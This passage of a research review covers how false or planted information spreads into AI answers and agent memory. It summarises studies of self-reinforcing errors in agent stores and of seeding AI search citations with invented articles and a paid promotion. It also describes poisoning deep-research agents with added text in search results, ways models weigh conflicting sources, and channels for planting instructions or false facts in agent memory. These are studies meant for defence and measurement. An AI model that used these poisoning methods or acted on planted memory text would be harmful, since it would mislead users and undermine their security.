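Telling authors that they have cited retracted papers does not solve the problem either. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 27 retracted papers from one research group, reported in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*. They emailed people responsible for 86 reviews and guidelines that had cited the papers as evidence, and reminded those who didn't reply. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62% but did not lead to more corrections. A year later, only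 nine publications had been corrected.

Mo and colleagues cite this trial for their 5% figure, although nine out of 86 is about 10%. The 5% probably comes from a different study, which would make this the same kind of citation error as the one described for axios.

Avenell and colleagues recommend marking affected publications until their authors have dealt with the problem. ClinVar's flags work similarly. Unlike many copied protein records, medical reviews cite their sources, but usually nobody is required to check those sources after a review is published.

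### An agent that reads its own notes

An agent copies its own errors when it saves a wrong answer and later retrieves it as evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the long-term effects of this copying in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*.

The experiment used an invented company, Baldrix Holdings, with a figure of 68.91 million that no model could know from its training, and a false version that differed by one digit. In the main test, the store began with ten records, nine of them false. At each of the 150 steps in a run, a program picked eight records at random, prompted the model for the figure and added its answer to the store. The program never deleted records or warned the model that some might be wrong.

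Five fairly small language models did 44 runs each, with different invented facts. Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with more than half of the records false, 39 with less than a third false, and only eight in between. The researchers call the 173 runs "captured". In many of them, every record was false except the original true one.

Two runs with the model Gemma 3 27B diverged at the first step, although in both the first eight records the model saw included seven false ones. In one run, the model gave the true figure, went on to do so in 148 of 150 steps, and reduced the share of false records in the store to 6.9%. In the other, it repeated the false figure, did so in 146 steps, and ended with a store that was 99.4% false. That store held more than 150 records with the false figure, all derived from the nine planted at the start, so an agent that counted them as separate evidence would have been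 very confident in it.

Stronger models were captured in 85% of their runs, although the researchers had predicted fewer than half. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, was captured in all 20 of its runs.

Models resisted false records better when they already knew the answer. One test used 36 real facts from Wikidata, with another real capital city as the false answer. When all eight records were false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the third of the facts they knew least well and 41% for the third they knew best. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the results for the invented company as an upper bound on the risk. The risk for notes about a user's preferences or a private project may be closer to that bound, because the model has no earlier knowledge of them.

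The true record was still in the store, but it became harder to find. In a separate test with stores that were 90% false, Gemma answered 18.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt. With eight attempts, each using a fresh selection of records, it answered 62.5% correctly at least once.

### Why the agent's store behaves differently

Chen and colleagues describe the store with an equation:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{\gamma(f) - f}{n}$$

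Here *f* is the share of false records, *n* is the number of records, and *γ(f)* is the average chance that the next answer is false. If *γ(f)* is higher than *f*, the false share tends to rise. Each new record changes the share less as the store grows.

The database illustration follows the same equation if *γ(f)* is replaced by the chance that a new entry is wrong:

$$(1-c)b + c\,[f + (1-f)p]$$

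This is linear in *f* and equals *f* at only one point, the long-run error rate. A large database should approach that rate whether it starts clean or full of errors. The agent's store instead went to one extreme or the other from the same starting point.

Part of the reason is that the agent sees eight records, whereas a database entry in the illustration copies one. The agent is more likely to give the false answer when more of the eight are false. With 70% of the store false, at least five of the eight would be false about 81% of the time, compared with about 6% of the time with 30% false. An agent that always followed a clear majority would therefore make a false majority larger and a false minority smaller.

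The real models did not simply follow the majority. For four of the five, the equation predicted that a store starting at 90% false would gradually become cleaner, yet most of their runs were captured. Chance matters more in a store of ten records than in a large one, but starting with 80 records hardly reduced the spread of outcomes. Chen and colleagues predicted each model's capture rate fairly well by simulating the loop with that model's measured copying behaviour, but they cannot fully explain why the runs split.

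The split affects how builders should judge a store. An average error rate can describe a database reasonably well, but few of the agent runs ended near their average. A builder who tests one run and sees the errors disappear from the store has learned little about how the next run will end.

### What helped and what did not

Adding true records worked best at the start. Chen and colleagues replaced 15 of the 150 answers with true ones and varied only the timing:

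| When the 15 true records went in | Share of runs captured |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Evenly throughout | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Fifteen true records dilute a small store more than a large one, which explains the order. They cut the false share from 90% to 36% in a store of ten records, nine of them false, but by only about a tenth of its value in a store of 145 records. Each rate in the table comes from just 15 runs. When the researchers repeated the test with 220 runs for each schedule, the order stayed the same, but the rate without any true records rose to 79%.

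A check that admitted an answer only if it matched the majority made stores that were already mostly false worse, because it accepted the falsehood and rejected the correction. The share of false answers rose to about 99% for every model. In stores that began mostly true, the same check helped or made no difference. Looking for outliers in protein databases has the same weakness, but here the majority consists of the agent's own earlier answers.

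A label showing where a record came from is useful only if it helps distinguish accurate records from inaccurate ones and the agent uses that distinction. In this test the labels did not help, because the agent's own notes were only as reliable as the records it had read. In the database illustration, by contrast, recording which entries were copies cut the error rate from 32% to 6%, because entries written from sources were more accurate and later entries copied only from those.

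These results may not carry over directly to commercial products. Most stores use similarity search instead of picking records at random, and when the researchers tried similarity search, the capture rate changed by 50 percentage points in stores that began 10% false. Many products also overwrite or delete old notes. Chen and colleagues contrast their work with Yang and colleagues' study of agent memories that replace records, in which the share of errors settles at a steady level. Replacement can remove an error completely, which is impossible in a store that only adds records, but it can also remove the last true record.

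## Field measurements: how posts by the public reach AI answers

Chen and colleagues put the nine false records into the agent's store themselves. In practice, much of what an agent reads comes from web searches, and anyone can write on some of the pages those searches return. Several research groups have measured how often such pages reach the short, cited answers of AI search platforms and the long reports that deep-research agents write after many searches. These studies didn't test whether an agent then saved what it read in a knowledge store.

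### How often AI answers cite public posts

Researchers have counted citations to the discussion site Reddit more often than citations to other informal sources. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms in March 2026. Of the 17,211 citations they collected, 572 (3.3%) led to Reddit, and all 572 came from four of the platforms. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found that 1.6% of citations led to Reddit in answers about politics, health and the environment from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

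AI models don't necessarily cite Reddit, even when they answer questions drawn from Reddit posts. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, turned Reddit posts into search questions and gave 1,000 of them to two OpenAI models with web search. Only 18 of the 4,932 citations (0.4%) were to Reddit.

The share of citations that go to sites hosting users' posts also varies by product. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, chose 176 questions on subjects where people often want to hear from other users, such as restaurants and cancelling a subscription. Eight such sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, received 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research.

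A site with a small share of citations can still affect many answers. Grok averaged 52 citations per question in Liu's test, so a site with 2% of them would average about one citation per answer. Citation counts also leave out pages that a system read but didn't cite.

Reddit is only one of the cited sites where the public can post. Of the ten sites that each platform cited most, an average of 8.2 let ordinary users publish, although professionals may have written many of the cited pages. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 such sites, and found low or moderate barriers to both on 15 of them.

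Most other counts come from marketing firms. Promptwatch's *How Did AI Search Engines Use Reddit in January 2026?* tells brands that its figures make Reddit marketing a core part of their plans. Zhang and colleagues cite Profound's analysis of over four billion citations, which ranks Reddit first across three AI services. Liu and colleagues list Profound among the companies that sell help with appearing in AI answers. The counts may be accurate, but these firms benefit if clients think the sources of AI answers are worth tracking and influencing.

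Promptwatch recorded a fall in ChatGPT's citations to Reddit in August 2026. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* reports that Reddit averaged 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations from 18 July to 7 August. Its share was below 1% by 14 August and then averaged 0.52% over several days, a drop of 86%. Citations to Reddit fell much less in two Google products, by 11% and 31%.

The firm's co-founder called the size of the drop provisional because a fault in data collection could have contributed. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* reports that the cause is unconfirmed and that a similar earlier drop had an unrelated cause. Willison (2026), an independent developer, looked for a change in leaked copies of ChatGPT's hidden instructions and found none. A share measured in one month may not predict the next month's share well.

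### Publishing articles about an invented concept

To test whether new posts reach AI answers, Liu and colleagues wrote articles on three topics: an invented engineering method called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. In April 2026 they published one article per topic on each of nine sites, then questioned the ten AI search platforms every day for a week.

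Each article contained made-up names and figures as markers. These markers did not appear in the AI answers or web searches checked before publication, so a marker in a later answer almost certainly came from the articles.

Eight of the ten platforms cited an article about the invented concept within seven days. The other topics did much worse:

| Topic | Platforms that cited an article | Answers that cited one | Answers with a marker |
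|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Future of junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages for each platform start on the day it first cited an article on the topic, so they exclude platforms that never did. Over the whole week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker. If each topic accounted for a third of the answers, the citation rates for the week were about 39% for the concept, 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the programmers.

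The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop and a television show, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or marker. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. DeepSeek did not cite the researchers' pages in either test.

In all five matched comparisons, the article on a site that AI platforms often cited appeared in answers before its counterpart on a site they rarely or never cited. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog drew no citations within a week. Ordinary users can post on many of the often-cited sites, so a knowledge store that gave each site a single trust tier would treat a stranger's first post like every other page there.

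As with the retracted trials, removing the source did not remove what depended on it. The researchers deleted the articles after 11 days, but several platforms, including ByteDance's Doubao, still cited them during the next four days.

Liu and colleagues also paid one company $14 to promote an invented research method. The company published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. This was a single purchase, so it shows that such a service can work but not how often.

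### Why an invented topic is the easiest case

A search for "Cactus Gravity Protocol" returns little except the researchers' articles. No older page contradicts them, and the model has no prior knowledge of the subject. In Chen's experiments, models repeated falsehoods more often when they had less prior knowledge of the subject. A test with an invented topic can therefore show whether a new post can reach an answer, but not whether a false post can displace a true one.

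The question about junior programmers had plenty of existing coverage and gave the weakest result, as one would expect. But the three topics also differed in subject and in the kind of question, so Liu and colleagues can't say how much of the gap was due to existing coverage. A citation or marker also doesn't show that an answer presented the claim as true, because the answer can include a figure along with doubts about it.

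Agents do get real questions that resemble the easy case. An agent can check a forum post about Axios against a README file and years of discussion, but a library released last week may have only one thread about its timeout. If a reply in that thread were false, there would be as little competing information as there was for the invented protocol.

### Adding a sentence to a page that agents already read

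Zhang and colleagues studied a different route, in which someone adds text to an existing page. Deep-research agents vary their searches but keep retrieving the same community pages. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

The researchers used software to intercept the search results of three open-source agents and add a recommendation for an invented product or service to the result for one page. They posted nothing online. The added text averaged about 13 words, and the original search extract averaged about 25. They ran this test on the 176 questions, which covered 11 topics.

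| Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report mentioned the invented name | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report mentioned the name, when search had returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the range in the last row, 38–51%, as a share of all reports, but 22–37% of all reports mentioned the name.

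The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The researchers chose the page that had come up most often in each agent's earlier searches, which a real attacker would have to guess. They also made sure the added words appeared in the search extract, whereas a search engine normally selects which lines to show. In a harder version, they added about 130 words to the end of up to three full Reddit threads per topic. The invented name still appeared in 18–31% of reports.

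Results also varied by topic. When searches returned the altered page, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. The researchers suggest that the model gave less weight to claims about an unknown currency. For weight-loss supplements, searches never returned the altered page, because hardly any community pages recurred in the results.

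After hearing that real subreddits were fighting AI-related spam, the researchers tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements and similar substances. The altered text reached the agent in 99 cases, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) mentioned a compound that does not exist.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model, so the rates may not apply to current models. The researchers did not attack the commercial agents, since that would have meant publishing false text on the live web. They also did not test how long such text would survive moderation.

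### The defences they tried

Blocking all eight user-content sites stops this attack. When the researchers tried it on Co-STORM, the average quality score, which another language model assigned, fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The agent did not search for replacements for the blocked pages, so it worked from 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. Zhang and colleagues warn that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience. For a question like the one about axios, blocking could remove the only page that explains the problem.

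Filters that look for odd text did poorly. They measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, on the theory that planted text looks unnatural. Here the planted text was more fluent than the posts people had written, so removing unusual passages would mostly have removed genuine posts.

Comparing finished reports did not help either. The altered reports closely resembled the clean reports on the same questions because the attack had changed only a sentence or so. A defender also wouldn't normally have a clean report to compare against.

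The researchers also considered having a language model screen each search result. They estimate that screening only results from user-content sites would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, but they report no test of how well the screening would work.

### What Reddit's own AI search keeps from a thread

Honest posts also change when AI answers use them. Goyal and colleagues studied this in Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature. They took 10,000 questions from posts in 20 advice communities, asked each one three times, and compared the comments used in the answers with other comments in the same threads.

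The answers tended to use comments that were already prominent. The typical selected comment had a higher score than about 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the typical comment left out. It also appeared 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for one left out. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected.

Votes filter out some bad advice, but early comments have more time to collect votes. A correction posted the next day may therefore never reach the AI's answer, even if it is right. The study did not check whether the selected comments were more accurate than the others.

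Rewriting then removed most signs that the comments described personal experience. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but 0.06% of those in the answers. "This worked for me" can become general advice, so a reader can no longer tell that it rests on one person's experience. Hedging words, by contrast, became slightly more common.

Some claims in the answers also lacked support. Two automatic checkers compared 2,000 claims with the comments behind them. One found no support for 28.8% of the claims and the other for 11.0%, and both flagged the same 8.7%. Such errors can occur even when every comment is true.

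Asking the same question again often produced different sources. Two runs used exactly the same posts 42% of the time for questions from large communities and 25% of the time for questions from small ones. An agent that saves such an answer without its sources may not be able to recover them by repeating the question.

### Cited pages that AI probably wrote

Some of the pages that AI systems cite were written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions to four AI search services and collected 26,266 different cited pages. They could extract text from 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, the AI-text detector that Wiki Education uses. Pangram rated about 16% of those pages as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

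The reported rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure matches its 765 flagged pages divided by all 10,453 pages it cited, including those the researchers could not read, so its rate among readable pages was probably higher.

Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. The researchers therefore treat 16% as a minimum. The 105 articles came from news and lifestyle sites, so the miss rate could differ for other pages.

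The audit did not check accuracy, and AI-written text is not necessarily false. The flagged pages included research articles and government pages, as well as pages from sites that appeared to contain only AI-written text. Such pages make corroboration harder to judge, because two that agree may come from the same model or repeat the same source, and a reader would seldom know. The researchers checked 200 flagged pages, and none stated that the author had used AI.

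### A reported campaign and the missing totals

*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in June, describes a commercial case on r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs. The subreddit's moderators said that companies selling peptides and hormone treatments had been covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their posts. The moderators responded by banning new posts about both subjects. The drawback is that the ban also excludes genuine experiences, as does blocking Reddit in an agent's searches.

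Reddit's communications chief later commented on the fall in ChatGPT citations. Axios quotes him as warning brands that using Reddit merely to influence AI platforms risks frustrating customers and isn't guaranteed to work.

The moderators' account is evidence of attempted manipulation, but it doesn't establish that any chatbot repeated the posts. The other studies can't show how common manipulation is, because Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues followed text they had supplied themselves, and the two audits examined ordinary answers without looking for manipulation. Readers can rarely tell from a cited page whether someone paid for it. Near-identical posts on several sites, or an account that suddenly changes subject, justify a closer look but don't prove that a company was responsible.

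Harm is even harder to measure because it depends on someone reading the false answer, believing it and acting on it. None of these studies followed users. To estimate how often people are misled, researchers would need a representative sample of real questions and answers, a way to identify the manipulated pages, and information about what people did next. AI companies have the records of real questions but do not publish them.

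## Controlled experiments: how language models weigh sources that disagree

An agent may retrieve a forum post and a manual page from its store and find that they disagree. The simplest design is to label each claim with its source and let the language model decide which to believe. Researchers have tested this by giving models conflicting claims and changing only the label, the wording or the number of copies. Most of the larger models can tell which of two labelled sources is more reliable, but how much this affects their answers varies widely between models.

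### Official sources against individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They invented the people, companies and places in the tests so that no model could have learned the answers in training. They also invented the sources, such as a newspaper in a fictional town or a social media user with a random name. Each test gave the model two small tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two answers. The study used 7,440 such pairs.

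The researchers measured how much the source labels changed the probability that the model gave to answer A:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither answer has a source label. If this rises to 60% when A is labelled as coming from a government agency and B from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. The researchers tested every pair in both orders because models also tend to favour an answer based on its position.

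Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The conflicting answers were equally plausible, so the test measured the models' preferences but not whether those preferences make them more accurate. A model that always preferred official sources would get Node.js's timeout wrong when using the Sails.js manual, which still gives the old value.

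### When a weaker source repeats itself

Repetition was enough to reverse this preference. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points |
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 points |
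| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media claim. In the third, the models stayed with the government's claim, although two people supported the other one. Repeating the text therefore had much more effect than the number of people supporting a claim.

Telling the models that repetition should not influence them helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Schuster and colleagues also retrained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer the same way with and without a repeated table. The retraining, together with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points. All 13 models are now out of date, and they had to answer without reasoning step by step.

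Real text contains many copies. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 news articles. They then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, in reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true:

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
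|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of false claims the model accepted. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the percentages show how the models treat copies, not how well they detect lies. The two small models, Llama and phi4, accepted far more claims when they saw three copies, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note every time.

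But Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent when the copies used different words. It still accepted 36% of the claims when told that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story. An agent that summarises the same page in several sessions could create the same problem, since its notes would differ in wording but have only one source.

Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, with different results. Metales and colleagues found that it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, whereas Schuster and colleagues found that repetition by a single source was enough to change its preference. The results probably differ because Metales and colleagues asked the model whether a single claim was true, while Schuster and colleagues made it choose between two.

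In medicine, repetition can be less obvious because several papers may report on the same clinical trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models can recognise that papers come from one trial and still give them too much weight as separate evidence.

### A single dubious source

An agent will often find only one claim on a subject, so it has nothing to compare it with. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, included this case in a test of media literacy. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various sources. These ranged from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation and satire. Every document carried a label showing its supposed source, and the prompt told the model to disregard untrustworthy ones. There were three tasks:

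- *Ignoring a dubious source.* Only an unreliable document contains the answer, so the model should reply that it doesn't know.
- *Resolving a contradiction.* A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one.
- *Filtering a summary.* The model summarises a subject from one reliable and one unreliable document, and should leave out facts that appear only in the unreliable one.

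The table gives the error rates when the unreliable document was in the style of 4chan. In the second and third tasks, the reliable document was in the style of the *New York Times*.

| Model | Only 4chan has the answer | 4chan contradicts the newspaper | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 24.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 13.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
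| o4-mini | 95.8% | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 3.0% | 54.3% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the newspaper when the two sources disagreed. But it almost always repeated 4chan's answer when it had no other answer, and it included 4chan's fact in more than half of its summaries. It could evidently tell the sources apart, so the errors came from failing to apply that judgement.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning shows how this can happen. While planning a summary, the model described one document as fan fiction to be used with caution, but then included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in that document.

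The four commercial models included facts from Reddit-style documents in 57–87% of their summaries. This is less clearly a mistake, because Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy. The first task is also strict, since it counts any answer except "I don't know" as an error. If the only source on a new library's timeout is one forum thread, the most useful answer might be to pass on the claim with a warning, which this task doesn't measure. Newer models have replaced all five in the table.

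### Which details make a claim persuasive

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested which details of a message influence a model's answer. They wrote workplace chats in which four sources gave different estimates, and asked the model for a single number. They changed how one of the four, an analyst, presented an estimate, and measured the analyst's influence with a *Source Preference Index* (SPI):

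$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's answer, *a* is the analyst's estimate and *c* is the average of the other three estimates. A model that ignores the analyst scores 0, and one that adopts the analyst's figure scores 1. A model that averages all four scores 0.25.

In one scenario, the question is what share of its customers a company keeps. The analyst's figure is 75%, and the others give 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%. If the model answers 60%, then

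$$\text{SPI} = \frac{60 - 46}{75 - 46} = \frac{14}{29} \approx 0.48$$

The analyst has moved the model almost halfway from the others' average, or about twice as far as equal weighting would.

A plausible description of the method, with statistics, had by far the largest effect. The plain version of the analyst's message only gave the estimate and mentioned a model of customer losses. The fuller version added that the analysis covered 18 months and 2,400 accounts, and gave a 95% confidence interval of 72–78%. When the other three sources disagreed with the analyst, details like these raised the SPI by an average of 0.445 across six models. Technical language that didn't suit the question had little effect.

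It is reasonable to give more weight to a well-described method, but the models gave almost as much to one with impossible statistics. In another version, the confidence interval was 74.97–75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the margin of error should be about

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 percentage points either way, so the stated interval is more than 50 times too narrow. Across the three scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 had an SPI of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. For all six models together, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did.

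When the researchers asked the models to review the customer claim on its own, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the group chat, Opus 4.5 questioned it in only 15% of its written reasoning and still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those cases. However, failure to apply what the models knew doesn't explain every error. In a marketing scenario with a subtler flaw, no model identified the problem more than 23% of the time, even in isolation. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so their reviews would be a poor way to filter out flawed claims.

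Prompts had mixed effects in Pradhan and Goley's experiments, although they conclude that prompts make models sceptical of good and bad statistics alike. Asking Opus 4.5 to check each source's statistics lowered the SPI by 0.24 for impossible statistics but only 0.05 for valid ones. With GPT-5.4, a detailed checklist lowered it by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones. The same checklist made Qwen3 32B give more weight to both kinds.

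Disclosing conflicts of interest changed the SPI by only 0.018 on average, and describing one of the other sources as a senior figure had no effect. But the disclosures were indirect. In the customer scenario, the analyst said "Same model I built when I sourced them", which hints at a personal stake in the company. In a public health scenario, the equivalent remark mentioned presenting the model at a conference, which sounds more like a qualification. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether language models would ignore a plain statement such as "this company pays me".

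### Tool results and plain text

The format of a stored claim might also affect how a model treats it. An agent can save a guess and later get it back as a tool result, with a record number and a date, as if it came from a database. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, ran three small studies of this in August with one model, Claude Opus 5. In an artificial task, the model had to give the colour code assigned to an item or abstain. Bronder planted a false code in different places and counted how often the model gave it.

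| Study | Where the false code appeared | Times the model gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 |
| 1 | Tool result | 14 of 24 |
| 1 | Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| 2 | Earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | Tool result | 7 of 24 |
| 3 | Tool result | 57 of 60 |
| 3 | Plain text that the prompt had announced | 60 of 60 |

In the first two studies, a tool result was more effective than plain text, but the instructions may explain this difference better than the format does. The prompts told the model to retrieve the record, and only the tool result fit that instruction. In the third study, the prompt told the model to inspect both a tool result and a record in plain text, and the plain text was just as effective.

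The "unchecked" label did not reduce false answers. It was added along with nine other fields, so its own effect is unclear. Together, the ten fields made the model less likely to give the code in a record when that code was correct. It did so in 11 of 12 trials without the fields and 3 of 12 with them.

Bronder notes that the model had no evidence that the planted code was false, so using it may have been the sensible way to complete the task. In a separate run, the model could freely check the code with a reliable tool. It did so in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code. Many stored claims can't be checked this way, but an agent can check a claim about axios's timeout by running axios.

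### Recognising a better source and relying on it

In many of these tests, the labels made the difference between the sources obvious, but real websites are harder to judge. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. It then told each model that a named news site had given a different figure, and measured how far the model changed its answer. The study used 132 real sites whose reliability earlier research had scored.

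The models changed their answers by nearly the same amount for reliable and unreliable sites. A site's popularity mattered about twice as much as its reliability, though neither mattered much. Newer and larger models were better at accepting corrections that brought their answers closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources. Simple instructions, such as asking a model to rate the site's reliability first, helped somewhat.

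A model can also detect a disagreement and leave it out of its answer. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash could tell with 93% accuracy whether documents disagreed about a claim. Yet when GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 32B answered 100 contentious questions, about half the claims in their answers were supported by one document and contradicted by another. Asking for balanced answers made little difference.

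The best evidence on recent models comes from *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), which tested 13 models in October, including GPT-6 Sol, the newest model in any of these studies. In each scenario, two sources with different track records gave conflicting reports. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it would choose. They then swapped the track records and changed nothing else. A model that relied on track records would switch to the other report.

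They also varied whether reports came from independent evidence or from the same original observation. The table shows how much each change affected the models' choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
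| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

All six models could almost always identify the better source, but Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice on that basis, while GPT-6 Sol always did. Replacing an agent's model could therefore change which stored claims the agent relies on, even if nobody edits the store.

These scenarios had no single right answer, so the effects don't measure how well the models performed. GPT-6 Sol's low figure for independence may mean only that the track records had already settled its choice. When the researchers added a trusted record that resolved the dispute, each of the six models gave the right answer at least 96% of the time.

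Instructions changed these habits in some models. Zhang, Jiang and Lu gave two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters a structured list of the evidence, then added a principle for weighing it. The principle increased the effect of swapping the track records by 39 and 47 points. A smaller Qwen model did not respond the same way.

A model that relies on labels is also easier to mislead with false ones. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source that the prompt described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. As the stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which Gemma followed the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, and Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4's rate stayed fairly stable. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing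 confirms that the source is real. If a store copies its source labels from the text it saves, anyone who can write that text can claim a better source and get models to give the text more weight.

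## Attack experiments: false statements in agent memory and ranking by source

An agent's builder can stop attackers from inventing their own source labels by having a program assign each label when it saves the text. The program can then use the labels to decide which stored items the language model reads. Several studies from 2026 tested such defences against text planted by attackers.

### How planted text gets into memory

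Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, listed the ways an outsider can plant text without any access to the store. They describe four "write channels", by which they mean occasions when an agent saves something:

- A text the agent reads tells it to remember something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems useful.
- The agent condenses a long session into a summary.
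- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

They also identify nine weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Two are in the language model, which can't reliably tell instructions from data or track which source a passage came from. Two are in vague prompts about what to save, and five are in the surrounding program, which typically runs no check between the decision to save a text and saving it.

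Their six classes of attack range from explicit commands to made-up facts. A web page might contain an instruction for the agent to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor login. A document about an office network might merely mention that staff routinely re-enter their passwords at an address, which belongs to the attacker. Other attacks repeat a message until it appears in a summary, or invent a record of a past success for the agent to imitate.

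Dash and colleagues ran the 3,240 attack cases in the MPBench test set on two agents that used the same language model. The planted text got into memory in 34% of cases with OpenClaw and 67% with HERMES. When it did, it affected a later session 17% of the time with OpenClaw and 65% with HERMES. HERMES saves text to memory more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. The gap between the two agents was widest for made-up facts. For that class, multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 27% on HERMES and 0.5% on OpenClaw.

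The researchers tested four filters designed to catch injected commands. The best one caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, and 43% of those without.

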